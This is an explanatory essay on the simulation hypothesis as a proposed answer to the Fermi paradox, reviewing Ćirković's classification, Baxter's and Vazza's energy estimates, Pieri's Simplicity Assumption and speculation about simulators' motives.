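# The simulation hypothesis as an answer to the Fermi paradox

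## What does the proposal say, and how does it differ from a zoo or a planetarium?

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we and the world we observe exist inside a computer simulation. Philosophers mostly discuss it for its own sake, but it also offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that we should have seen other civilizations by now and the fact that we haven't. According to this answer, we see no other civilizations because whoever made the simulation didn't include any.

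The paradox takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, a long review of the proposed answers, puts the problem as a mismatch between timescales. A civilization that set out to colonize the Galaxy would need somewhere between 1 million and 100 million years. The lowest figures assume self-replicating probes, machines that reach a planetary system, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies onward, but the paradox survives without them. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Calculations by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver put the median age of Earth-like planets in the Milky Way at about 6.4 billion years, so a typical one is older than Earth by 1.9 billion years, give or take 0.7 billion. Even the slowest colonization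 on Ćirković's range would fit into that head start nineteen times over. (The head start shrinks slightly, to 1.7 billion years, in Ćirković (2020), in *Velika tišina*, the Serbian edition of his later book, where he adds that more precise studies have found a larger gap.)

We can infer a civilization's age from its planet's age only if life elsewhere develops at roughly the pace it did on Earth. If it does, the Galaxy should hold civilizations a billion years older than ours.

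Extraterrestrial civilizations would not have to visit us to be noticed. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilizations by the energy they command. A type I civilization uses the resources of a planet, a type II those of a star and a type III those of a galaxy. Engineering on the two larger scales should be detectable across interstellar distances, and Ćirković considers the failure of surveys to find any type III civilization in other galaxies part of the puzzle. Astronomers had found no concrete sign of life beyond Earth by late September 2026, according to Starr (2026) in *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*. This observation is called the Great Silence, as distinct from the paradox that people derive from it.

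Some researchers doubt that the silence needs explaining. The astronomer Jason Wright objects that we have barely begun to search. In a 2018 review of Ćirković's book *The Great Silence*, he also questions the assumption that some old technological species would by now dominate the Milky Way's energy budget. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that when the scientific uncertainties are treated properly, it is not unlikely that we are alone in the Galaxy, or even in the observable universe. If either objection holds, the simulation hypothesis has much less to explain. The rest of this discussion treats the puzzle as real because the people who propose exotic answers to it do.

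### From the simulation argument to an empty sky

The simulation hypothesis came into this debate from outside. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published what is now known as the simulation argument. Its conclusion is that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Civilizations at our stage almost always die out before they are able to run detailed simulations of conscious people.
2. Civilizations that are able to run such simulations almost never run many ancestor simulations, meaning simulations of people like their own forebears.
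3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

Bostrom argued that if many civilizations survive and choose to run ancestor simulations, simulated people will vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, and someone with experiences like ours should expect to be simulated. A reader can accept every step of this argument and still reject the simulation hypothesis, for instance by thinking that civilizations nearly always go extinct before they can run such simulations. Bostrom reasoned from the growth of computing power and what our own descendants might do with it, not from anything about aliens.

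Ćirković calls the connection to Fermi's question "trivial to see" and explains in a single sentence that other civilizations probably lie beyond the scope of the simulation, just as a computer model of the Sun's interior leaves out the other stars. A researcher who models the Sun wants the temperature and pressure at each depth. She leaves Sirius out because it makes no difference to those, not because she wants to hide it.

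The analogy is good, but it makes the proposal look a little more plausible than it is. A model of the solar system leaves out all other stars. Our sky contains stars, planets around them and billions of galaxies, so the makers of a simulated world would have included all of these, or at least their appearance, and left out only the inhabitants. That omission is more selective, so the proposal needs some explanation of what the makers wanted.

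If the proposal is right, the Great Silence is not direct evidence about base reality, the unsimulated world in which the first simulators live. That world might contain many civilizations or only one. Even the timescales that generate the paradox may apply only within our simulation, since they come from measurements of simulated planets in a simulated Galaxy. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) suggest in a footnote to *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* that even the idea of a galaxy could exist only inside our simulation.

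### What is real in each case

Popular accounts confuse this proposal with two similar ideas, the zoo hypothesis and the planetarium hypothesis. The three are easiest to tell apart by what is real in each.

In the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, everything we see is real, and aliens know about us but keep out of sight, perhaps for ethical, prudential or practical reasons. Ball also considered a darker variant in which Earth is a laboratory and we are the experiment. The standard objection is that everyone would have to cooperate for a very long time, and one dissident group could end the arrangement with a radio transmitter. Defenders reply that the oldest civilization might have a lead of a hundred million years over the next, enough to impose a rule on all latecomers. According to the blog Centauri Dreams, Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch see many problems with the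 hypothesis but still think it explains the silence better than any other.

In the planetarium hypothesis, the science fiction writer Stephen Baxter suggested that an advanced civilization has surrounded us with an artificial display built to make the universe look empty. On the plainest reading, we are still flesh and blood on a real planet, and there are real aliens beyond the display. But Baxter (2001), in *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, writes of "an artificial universe", perhaps a kind of virtual reality, and estimates the energy needed to generate it. That wording could also describe a full simulation, and Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox VII* presents the planetarium hypothesis as the idea that humanity is in a simulation run by aliens.

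Grouping the simulation hypothesis with the zoo and planetarium hypotheses obscures two important differences. First, a planetarium shows an artificial sky to real people, whereas in the simulation hypothesis the same computation produces both us and the sky. Second, the simulation hypothesis doesn't require deception. A zookeeper or planetarium builder must intend that we see nobody, but a simulator might not have bothered to include anyone else.

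The makers can also differ. The zoo and planetarium hypotheses both require nearby, very capable aliens, so under either one Fermi was right to expect aliens and our view of the sky is misleading. A simulation requires only someone to run it, who need not be an alien. In Bostrom's ancestor simulations, the makers are descendants of the original humans, in which case there may be no aliens anywhere, simulated or otherwise. Turchin and colleagues think alien makers are more likely, because Bostrom's first two claims concern what happens to civilizations like ours and what our descendants decide. Even if humanity died out early or rejected simulations on ethical grounds, someone else could simulate creatures like us. They add that there may never have been an original Earth, only a non-human intelligence testing different starting conditions for biological evolution. The simulation hypothesis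 answers the paradox whether the makers are human or alien, so it leaves open whether aliens exist, which is what most people asking Fermi's question wanted to know.

### Ćirković's classification and his verdict

Ćirković sorts the dozens of proposed answers to the paradox by which background assumption each one gives up. The timescales and the silence contradict each other only if one also assumes three things: realism (there is a material world whose properties we usually perceive correctly), Copernicanism (neither Earth nor our position as observers is special), and gradualism (the processes at work today are a guide to the past). Giving up Copernicanism leads to a "rare Earth" answer, in which complex life needs a combination of conditions that hardly ever occurs. Giving up gradualism leads to what he calls a neocatastrophic answer, in which disasters of some sort have so far kept civilizations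 from spreading or showing themselves. His later book, *The Great Silence* (2018), has a fourth class, "logistic" answers, which rest on universal physical, economic or metabolic limits, according to CERN Courier's review.

Ćirković calls answers that give up realism "solipsist", meaning that our observations fail to show the world as it is. Nobody in this debate holds the doctrine the word normally refers to, that only one's own mind is certain to exist. The simulation hypothesis counts as solipsist because it implies that every astronomical observation is of the contents of a computation. It fits the category slightly awkwardly, though. Ćirković summarizes the solipsist reply to Fermi as "They are here", but if our simulators are post-human historians, extraterrestrials are not here and may not exist anywhere. The zoo hypothesis is awkward in the opposite way, since it implies that what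 we see is largely accurate but incomplete.

Besides these assumptions, Ćirković uses a test that he takes from the astronomer David Brin and calls non-exclusivity, which favors answers that rest on few independent causes. A nuclear war that destroys one civilization explains nothing about the others, so nuclear war would resolve the paradox only if many separate causes happened to make every civilization destroy itself. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* notes that even if 99% of civilizations annihilated themselves, that would do little to resolve the paradox. A gamma-ray burst that sterilizes a large part of the Galaxy meets the test better because it is a single cause.

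Ćirković argues that the zoo and planetarium hypotheses violate non-exclusivity because both assume that alien cultures behave alike on a large scale. This objection seems right for the zoo but less clearly so for the planetarium, since a civilization able to fake the whole sky could presumably also keep uncooperative neighbours out. He thinks the simulation hypothesis meets the requirement because a simulated world is likely to be designed and to have limits in space and time. A single maker's decision about what to include applies to everyone inside.

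That is surely correct for any single simulation. But if many civilizations run simulations and a good share of them fill their simulated galaxies with aliens, someone in a simulation should no longer expect to see an empty sky. To restore the explanation, one has to claim that simulators mostly leave aliens out, and non-exclusivity was meant to discourage such claims about how civilizations in general behave. Ćirković therefore seems a bit generous in judging that the hypothesis passes this test, although the claim is weaker than the one the zoo hypothesis needs. It allows a few exceptions, because a simulator who includes aliens in her own world does not add any to ours.

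His overall verdict is mixed. He lists the solipsist answers roughly from least to most viable, starting with flying saucers, followed by special creation, the zoo, directed panspermia (the idea that someone deliberately seeded Earth with microbes), the planetarium and finally the simulation hypothesis. He says the simulation hypothesis "might, indeed, be quite probable" given further assumptions about the growth of computing power and the falling cost of processing information. He also notes that all the solipsist answers have the advantage of not depending on how likely life or intelligence is to arise. A rare-Earth theorist, by contrast, has to show that some step is improbable, and the discovery of complex life on another planet would weaken her case. The simulation hypothesis is compatible with any discovery in biology, which also means that no such discovery can count in its favour.

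Yet Ćirković also calls the solipsist answers "a council of despair" and says that he mentions them mostly for logical completeness. He places most of them outside science as ordinarily understood, because they are impossible to test or testable only over enormous spans of space and time. His main objection is that they give up realism, on which nearly all of science depends, while less drastic options remain. Giving up Copernicanism or gradualism would do less damage, because Copernicanism is a more specific commitment and gradualism has already lost its standing in the earth and planetary sciences. This is a reason to examine other answers first, but it doesn't show that the simulation hypothesis is false, and Ćirković himself warns against treating these ideas as improbable merely because they are desperate.

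Nine years later, in *The Great Silence* (2018), Ćirković gave letter grades to 36 hypotheses. Broderick's (2019) review of the book reproduces the list, which includes the simulation hypothesis among thirteen solipsist entries, and reports that nine hypotheses failed outright. The only A-minus went to a rare-Earth answer, the "Gaian window", on which few planets ever develop the stable feedback between life and climate that keeps them habitable. A reader's review on Goodreads (2018) adds that the only B-plus went to "deadly probes", self-replicating machines that destroy every civilization they find. If that account is accurate, the simulation hypothesis got a B at best. The same reader's list of favourites also omits it. The solipsist idea on that list is the "new cosmogony", which Ćirković borrowed from the novelist Stanisław Lem. In this scenario, civilizations billions of years old have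 worked their engineering so deeply into nature that we mistake it for the laws of physics.

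## Could such a sky be built, and could we tell?

Baxter's planetarium hypothesis has an advantage over most of the ideas on Ćirković's list because Baxter quantified it. He estimated how much energy a civilization would need to surround us with a false universe and compared that with the energy available to each Kardashev type. A computer that simulates the people as well as the sky would face similar physical limits, at least if it runs in a universe like ours.

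### Baxter's calculation

The physicist Stephen Webb (2015) works through the argument in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens*. Baxter's standard is a perfect simulation, one that no conceivable experiment could distinguish from the real system. Anything less contains an inconsistency that a sufficiently curious inhabitant might find. To make a perfect copy of an object, the builders need enough memory to record its exact physical state, so the memory required depends on how much information that state contains.

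Jacob Bekenstein showed that quantum physics sets a ceiling on this. The information inside a sphere of radius R (in meters) that holds a mass M (in kilograms) can't exceed

I = (2πc / ħ ln 2) × M × R ≈ 2.5 × 10⁴³ × M × R bits,

where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A person of 70 kilograms fits inside a sphere about a meter in radius, which gives 70 × 1 × 2.5 × 10⁴³, or a little under 2 × 10⁴⁵ bits. For a hydrogen atom the limit is about a million bits. Webb notes that natural objects seem to hold far less information than the bound permits.

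Thermodynamics also sets a minimum on the energy a simulation needs. On Baxter's figures, a type I civilization could perfectly simulate about 10,000 square kilometers of Earth's surface, up to a height of about one kilometer, which would have been too small to deceive the people of ancient Sumer. A type II civilization could have fooled Columbus, but Captain Cook's voyages might have revealed inconsistencies. A type III civilization could simulate a sphere with a radius of about 100 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

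So a type III civilization could perfectly simulate our present world. But Baxter calculated that no conceivable virtual-reality generator could contain humans once they had spread over about 100 light years and stayed in contact with one another. The hypothesis would then no longer hold, though that point is far off.

### What Voyager 1 rules out

Webb thinks we have already run a version of the test. When he wrote, the Voyager 1 probe was 127 AU from home and "didn't bump into a metal wall painted black". Since a type III civilization can't make a perfect simulation that large, he concludes that we don't live in a perfect one. The margin has grown since then. According to NASA's *Mission Status*, Voyager 1 was 25.9 billion kilometers (about 173 AU) from Earth on 18 November 2026, a distance that light takes a full day to travel.

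I'd resist the inference is what a cautious reader might say at this point, and there are several reasons to.

Webb acknowledges that the calculation assumes the builders are subject to our laws of physics. If they can alter Boltzmann's constant, it doesn't apply to them. The inference also assumes that no one could have more than the resources of a single galaxy, and that a rough limit is a sharp one. In Bekenstein's formula, the information is proportional to mass times radius. Moving the boundary from 100 to 173 AU adds hardly any mass, because the Sun has nearly all of it, so the number of bits rises by only about 73%, much less than the variation in energy output between galaxies.

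Voyager 1 can now detect little of its surroundings. NASA switched off its cameras in February 1990, long before it passed 100 AU, and by April 2026 only its magnetic field and plasma wave instruments were still running. A builder could supply a small amount of plausible data for those two instruments. In a planetarium, the probe is a real object and still needs physical space to travel through, but in a full simulation it is also data and would hit a wall only if someone programmed one.

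The remaining conclusion is narrower than Webb's. If the builders share our physics and command no more than roughly one galaxy, they haven't perfectly simulated everything out to Voyager 1, though they may have simulated it imperfectly, as Webb accepts. Voyager 1 took 49 years to cover one light-day, and at that pace it would need about 1.8 million years to reach Baxter's larger limit of 100 light years.

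### Simulating only what people look at

Bostrom set out the simulation argument in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), where he called it obviously infeasible to simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics. But he thought a simulator would need only enough detail to keep the people inside from noticing anything irregular. It could leave out the microscopic structure of Earth's interior, store distant stars and galaxies in highly compressed form, and fill in what an electron microscope shows when somebody looks through one.

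This greatly reduces the computation needed. Bostrom cites a design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would carry out 10²¹ instructions per second, and an estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. He estimates that simulating all of human history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, mostly to simulate people's brains. The planet-mass computer could do that in a millionth of a second.

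Bostrom (2025) adds, in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, that simulators could deal with mistakes by rerunning the world from a saved point or editing the memory of anyone who had seen something odd. They would also have direct access to every simulated brain, so they could tell where someone was about to look. These measures make the hypothesis easier to believe because the simulation would need less computing power, but they also make it harder to test, which was Ćirković's complaint about solipsist answers in general.

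### Vazza's three cases

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the Bologna astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues that even a reduced simulation is impossible. He uses the Bekenstein bound to count the bits, then calculates the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires to erase them. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so he favors the simulation by assuming that the computer runs as cold as the background radiation of space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

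| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Energy to encode it once (erg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| Earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Earth in low detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ erg, and the first simulation would need thirty orders of magnitude more. Encoding Earth in full detail would take about as much energy as pulling the Milky Way apart, and the computer would need roughly the same amount again at every time step.

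This is hard to reconcile with Baxter's result. Both men start from the Bekenstein bound, yet Baxter lets a type III civilization simulate a sphere that includes the Sun, while by Vazza's figures simulating Earth alone would take a galaxy's entire output of starlight for roughly twenty million years. This may be partly because Vazza counts the maximum information Earth could hold, not the much smaller amount it probably does hold. If his method is the right one, a perfect simulation was never possible under our physics and Voyager 1 is irrelevant.

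The low-detail case matters most because it is meant as a partial concession to Bostrom. Vazza sets the level of detail by the most energetic neutrinos that physicists have detected, which pass through the planet and have energies of around 10¹⁷ electronvolts. A particle's energy fixes its wavelength, here about 10⁻²¹ centimeters, and Vazza reasons that a coarser simulation couldn't reproduce the detections. Storing an Earth at this level of detail would take only as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes.

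To follow the neutrinos, the simulation must advance in steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so every simulated second takes more than 10³¹ operations on each bit. Vazza calculates that a black hole, the fastest computer that known physics allows, would need between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 1.3 million to 100 million years, to simulate one second. (Vazza's paper gives the lower figure as 14 million years, apparently because of a unit conversion error.) Running in real time would require converting more than the mass of all the stars in the visible universe into energy every second. If the time step only had to match the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, the simulation would still run up to ten thousand times slower than real time.

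Multiplying the bits by the operations gives about 10⁸² operations for one second of Vazza's least demanding simulation of Earth. Bostrom's highest estimate for all of human history is 10³⁶. The estimates differ so much because they describe different simulations. Vazza's computer tracks every point inside the planet at all times in case a neutrino passes through, while Bostrom's only has to produce a believable reading at the detector.

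Bostrom says that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation, including Vazza, "miss the point". Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown (2026) made the same objection in a commentary in the journal that published Vazza's paper. In their account of it, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they quote the physicist Tom Campbell's remark that "Dots of light are cheap", which refers to the night sky.

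Vazza anticipated this reply. He grants that physics can't exclude a simulation of one person's brain with everything else hallucinated. With many people, he argues, the simulator needs a consistent model of the world behind their experiences, and once they start doing experiments that model quickly grows into a detailed planet. Edge and Brown answer that he asserts this growth without demonstrating it. They have a point, but nobody has calculated how much computing it would take to keep billions of people's observations consistent either. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that some shortcuts fail when people build devices that exploit microscopic physics and then check the results. A computer is such a device, and a simulator can't get the right answer to a hard calculation without doing it. But all the computers on Earth together perform far fewer than 10⁴² operations per second, so it seems a simulator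 with that capacity could do these calculations in full.

A footnote may be the most useful part of Vazza's paper for the Fermi paradox. In both of his Earth cases, he allows that the simulator could keep astronomers busy with fake data using modest resources, so an empty sky would add almost nothing to what simulating the planet requires. He also cites his own earlier finding that about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or five petabytes, can encode the statistical evolution of the largest structures in the observable universe.

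Vazza's conclusion is also limited to outer universes with physics like ours. He generated a million imaginary universes in which six physical constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, varied over twenty orders of magnitude. In many of them, with constants very different from ours, someone could run the low-detail Earth in real time on the equivalent of a nuclear reactor's output. If the outer universe has different laws altogether, he thinks we can't say anything about it, just as a conscious character in Pac-Man would have no way to work out that gravity exists.

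Supposing that the simulators' physics differs from ours seems to undercut Bostrom's argument, because his estimates of computing power come from our physics. Bostrom replies that if we aren't simulated, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument holds, and if we are, its third claim, that we live in a simulation, is already true.

### Does logic forbid a simulation?

A broader objection would apply to any computer, however powerful. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) treat a final theory of physics as a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system can't define truth for its own statements, and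 Gregory Chaitin proved that it can't settle statements above a certain complexity. Faizal and colleagues infer that a complete account of nature needs a further, non-algorithmic layer that certifies the truths the rules can't prove. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would lack this layer. They conclude that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they confuse proving things about a system with running it. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a few fixed rules. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down, but any laptop can run the game, because working out the next step doesn't require an answer to that question. To show that a computer can't simulate our universe, someone would have to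 find a physical process that computes something no ordinary computer could (hypercomputation), and nobody has found one.

Redden seems to be right. Faizal and colleagues cite real theorems, such as the proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. But those theorems concern the eventual behavior of every system in an infinite class, and a simulator only has to compute what one system does next. Simulated physicists could also prove Gödel's theorem and make the same argument.

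The premise that would seriously weaken the simulation hypothesis comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians grasp truths no computer could. If human thought isn't computable, no program can produce people like us. But most logicians who have examined the argument reject it, and Gödel's theorem doesn't establish its conclusion without further assumptions about the reliability of human reasoning.

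### What a trace might look like

Suppose, then, that a simulation is possible. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) reviews the traces that alien technology might leave, and a few of its pages cover signs that the universe itself is such a trace. Vidal and colleagues list these signs without vouching for the merit of each one.

The best developed proposal comes from Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2014), in *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation*. Physicists who simulate nuclear forces divide space and time into a grid, which has preferred directions. If our space were such a grid, the most energetic cosmic rays would behave differently depending on their direction relative to it. Above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, these rays lose energy to the background radiation, and on a grid this limit would vary across the sky. The observed limit already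 implies that any grid spacing is below about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ centimeters. Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use such a crude method, or would waste resources on a uniform grid across the whole universe. He points out that physicists already have techniques that remove this kind of artifact.

Other entries in the review are less precise. Rounding errors might show up as a slow drift in the constants of nature or a momentary violation of a conservation law. Some authors see quantum indeterminacy as a way to save computation, much as a video game draws a scene only when a player looks at it. This fits poorly with another entry, on how certain quantum systems are exponentially hard for ordinary computers to simulate, which would make quantum mechanics a strange choice for designers trying to save computation. Vidal and colleagues suggest looking for evidence that nature avoids states that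 are too hard to compute. They also mention a proposal, rebutted by a later study, that the simulators left a message in the background radiation.

A positive result from any of these searches would be startling, but unfamiliar physics could also explain it. A negative result would rule out only simulators careless enough to leave the traces being searched for. Bostrom thinks that if a decisive experiment existed, we should probably not perform it, because simulators who wanted to study an undisturbed history might shut down a simulation whose inhabitants had discovered they were in one.

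### Occam's razor

Webb's main objection rests on Occam's razor rather than on energy or experiments. A thrown ball follows a parabola. This could be because the ball is a real object that obeys the law of gravity, or because a machine contains rules that imitate such a ball. Both explanations fit what we see, but the second adds a machine and explains nothing more, so we should prefer the first. Webb applies the same reasoning to the sky, and he finds it close to paranoid to suppose that a type III civilization would go to such lengths to persuade us that the universe is empty. He says Baxter proposed the idea only as a possibility to eliminate.

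Occam's razor seems decisive against the planetarium hypothesis, which has nothing in its favor except that it would account for the silence. The simulation hypothesis has a separate argument behind it. Bostrom assumes that the world is much as it appears and argues from what computers in such a world could eventually do, rather than asking us to prove that our experiences aren't deceptive. This gives us a reason to add the extra machinery, but only a conditional one, since the argument leaves open two other possibilities in which the world we see isn't simulated.

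Bostrom mentions in passing the possibility of a parallel argument for planetariums, which he calls a "Truman-Show-ification" argument, after the film about a man who unknowingly lives on a stage set. It would need artificial skies to be so common that most people with experiences like ours live under one. Every planetarium, however few resources it takes to build, needs a real planet with a real population, whereas Bostrom's planet-sized computer could simulate a million human histories in a second.

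## Why would the simulators leave other civilizations out?

If a simulator can feed astronomers fake data with little computation, as Vazza allows, then a sky full of alien activity would be almost as easy to produce as an empty one. The simulator therefore needs some reason to prefer the empty sky. She may be saving computation, she may want us to believe that we are alone, or she may have copied a base reality whose sky is also empty.

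### Pieri's Simplicity Assumption

The argument from computing resources is the only one of these that anyone has worked out in much mathematical detail. In *The Simplicity Assumption and Some Implications of the Simulation Argument*, Pieri (2021) assumes that we are in a simulation and asks what kind. He reasons that if a fraction X of all simulations of civilizations like ours have some feature, we should expect our own world to have it with probability X. What we should expect to see then depends on which simulations people run most often.

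Pieri's Simplicity Assumption is that the more computation a simulation of a civilization takes, the less likely we are to pick it at random from all such simulations ever run. At first, simulators can run only simulations that need little computation, and later they can run enormous numbers of them. A scientist who wants good statistics will choose the simplest model that contains what she is studying and run it many times. Pieri compares simple simulations to the 1979 Atari game Asteroids, which is still included in newer games and used to test machine learning programs. He thinks people have started up the old Atari games far more often than recent ones. Most simulators might find simple simulations boring, but the few who didn't could easily run more simulations than everyone else.

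He offers two toy models of how strong this effect is. He considers both unrealistic and expects the truth to lie between them.

In the weak version, simulators devote equal computing power to simulations of every size and let the large ones run for many periods. They can then run n simulations that need one unit of computation for every one that needs n units, so a simulation that needs 1,000 times as much computation is 1,000 times less likely.

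In the strong version, every simulation has to finish within one period, and simulators with n units of computing power are equally likely to divide it up in any possible way. Four units can go to one simulation of cost 4, to a 3 and a 1, to two 2s, to a 2 and two 1s, or to four 1s. Across these five divisions, the largest simulation appears once and the smallest appears seven times. The imbalance grows very quickly with n. If pₙ is the probability of being in a simulation of cost n, Pieri's estimate is

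p₁ / pₙ ≈ exp(π√(2(n − 1)/3)) / (n − 1),

which makes a simulation that costs 1,000 times as much about 10³² times less likely.

To apply this, he needs to know what makes a simulation expensive. His formula is

C ∝ S × T / A,

where C is the cost, S is the size of the region that the computer simulates in detail, T is the running time, and A is the coarseness of the detail, meaning the shortest distance over which the computer works anything out. This is a lower bound, because it assumes that the cost rises only in proportion to the number of atoms. Pieri expects simulators to make A as large as our observations permit, and then treats it as fixed.

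Nothing we have done so far requires simulated detail beyond one or two light years from the Sun. The hundreds of stars within 25 light years have a total mass of roughly 100 Suns. Since the Sun contains 99.85% of the solar system's mass, simulating that larger region for the same length of time means handling at least 100 times as many atoms. Such a simulation is therefore at least 100 times less likely on the weak version and about 10⁹ times less likely on the strong one. For the whole Milky Way, the factor is a trillion on the weak version and a number with more than a million digits on the strong one.

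Pieri concludes that humanity will not achieve significant interstellar travel, because such travel would force the simulators to fill in other stars. Conscious aliens would also need detailed surroundings, so the same factor of 100 gives him an upper limit of 1% on our chance of ever contacting another intelligent species. In his account, we see no aliens because most habitable planets lie outside the detailed region. He also presents his conclusion about interstellar travel as a test. If humans did spread across the Galaxy, the simulation hypothesis would become extremely unlikely, unless algorithms can simulate a universe using an amount of computation that grows much more slowly than the number of atoms.

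### Do the numbers hold up?

The 1% limit doesn't follow from the weak version alone. Pieri compares a simulation that needs 1 unit of computation with one that needs 100, but there are many possible amounts above 100, and each adds to the total probability. If simulations came at every whole number of units from one to a trillion, with likelihoods inversely proportional to the computation needed, about 82% of them would need 100 units or more. Many of those would use the extra computation for finer detail or a longer run, so this doesn't make contact likely.

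The strong version has a different problem. Its enormous ratios hold when the larger simulation takes up the simulators' entire capacity. Pieri also applies them to all later periods, but with a million units of computing power, the same counting method gives only about 107 simulations that need 1 unit for each one that needs 100. The strong version turns into the weak one as the simulators gain computing power.

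An astronomer might also object to estimating the required computation from mass, since nearly all the atoms in Pieri's solar system are inside the Sun, where nobody can go. Pieri argues that simulators can't approximate local physics very much because we can probe it. But Bostrom's simulators leave out most of Earth's interior, and they could presumably treat the interiors of stars the same way. Most of the computation would then go to inhabited planets, and adding one alien planet would roughly double the total instead of multiplying it by 100. Pieri anticipates this objection by arguing that the space in between needs simulating too, but by his own figures interstellar space has at most about half an atom per cubic centimeter.

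The Simplicity Assumption also supports a conclusion Pieri wants to avoid, that we are "solo players", single minds that receive a stream of perceptions with no full world behind them. He admits that this is overwhelmingly likely unless we rule it out. Turchin and colleagues estimate that simulating one human mind takes between 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ operations per second, while simulating every atom in the observable universe takes more than 10⁸⁰. They accept that simulations centered on one observer should be the most common.

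Pieri excludes these cases by assumption, but thinks his predictions would hold even if they were included. In *Simpler simulations are more likely. But so are simpler universes*, an online discussion of the idea, he argues that a computer can't send a mind the right perceptions without computing what is happening around it. A single-player video game still has to compute its world, though he notes that developers take shortcuts, such as forgetting footprints a player left hours ago in a distant part of the map. But a solo player sees what look like eight billion other people, and simulators willing to fake all of them could have faked some aliens too.

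The assumption that simulators save computation would also lead us to expect a less accomplished humanity. Pieri notes that a world where Earth's gravity was too strong for rockets would have taken less computation to simulate than one where people explored the solar system. He suggests that no step so far compares with the jump to interstellar travel, and that we may be close to the simplest civilization that is still interesting, perhaps because we recently developed computers. But this weakens the argument that simulators would leave out aliens to save computation. If they would use more computation to make a world interesting, we need some reason to think they wouldn't also use it to include aliens.

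A more basic difficulty is that Pieri's calculation covers only aliens with experiences like ours. He sets aside "non-player characters", the scripted figures in a video game. But a simulated trace of aliens doesn't need a mind behind it. A structure built around a star to collect its light would look from Earth like a star that was faint in visible light and bright in infrared. A radio message is a short string of data. Even a conversation would be manageable to simulate, because a reply from a civilization 25 light years away would arrive 50 years after we sent the question. The computing power required could at most explain why the simulation contains no conscious aliens, not why we see no sign of any.

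In *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) offer a version that handles this better. They divide the computation needed to simulate a person into the part for the mind and the part for its environment. The more computation the environment takes, the fewer people the same computer can simulate, so simulators would take Bostrom's shortcut and compute detail only where somebody is looking. Far from Earth, the default physics may be too simple for life to arise, in which case nobody there can build self-replicating probes and send them to us.

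In this account, aliens are absent because they fail to evolve, not because the simulators decide to exclude them. Faking any trace of them would take deliberate extra work. A sympathetic reader could say this seems like the right kind of explanation, but it depends on simulators who let life develop from the physics instead of scripting it. The simulators could also still add a signal if they had a use for one.

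### Simulators who want us to be alone

Simulators might leave out other civilizations to keep them from interfering with an experiment. Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Our Reality*, suggest that our simulator is a "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligent machine that gathers resources for some goal most people would find pointless. It expects to meet rival machines as it expands through space, so it simulates many biological civilizations to learn what sorts of superintelligence they tend to build. Because aliens might have forbidden us to build a dangerous one, Miller and Turchin think we are worth simulating only if we are "unconstrained by aliens".

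This gives the simulator a motive that doesn't depend on how much computing power a simulation needs. However, it requires only an absence of interference, not complete silence. The ruins of a dead civilization, or a faint signal from another galaxy, wouldn't stop us from building anything, though they might change what we chose to build. Miller and Turchin also concede that efficient simulations of this kind might not contain conscious observers, in which case we couldn't be living in one.

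Simulators studying their own history might run an ancestor simulation, which recreates their past. If their ancestors saw no sign of other civilizations, we would see none either, and the simulators would not need to manipulate our beliefs. This still leaves Fermi's question unanswered for base reality, where the original humans lived. If the simulation is faithful and those humans eventually found aliens, we will find them too, provided it runs that long.

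### Simulators who want aliens

Other simulators might want to include alien civilizations. In *Simulations and the Fermi paradox*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2012) asked whether the simulators would want "full Bayesian realism", a world where things turn up about as often as a well-informed observer should expect, or something more dramatic. He observed that they had included animals, but so far no self-replicating probes and no supernovae set off by aliens to advertise their presence. Aliens could still appear later, at a point that was statistically implausible but made the story more dramatic.

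His fellow economist Robin Hanson (2012) replied in *Silence Suggests Sim?* that aliens would, if anything, make a story more valuable. That seems right, given how many of our own stories include them. Someone who simulates worlds for entertainment would therefore probably not make one without aliens, unless she planned to add them later. Her simulation would last as long as it held her attention, and we have no basis for predicting how long that would be.

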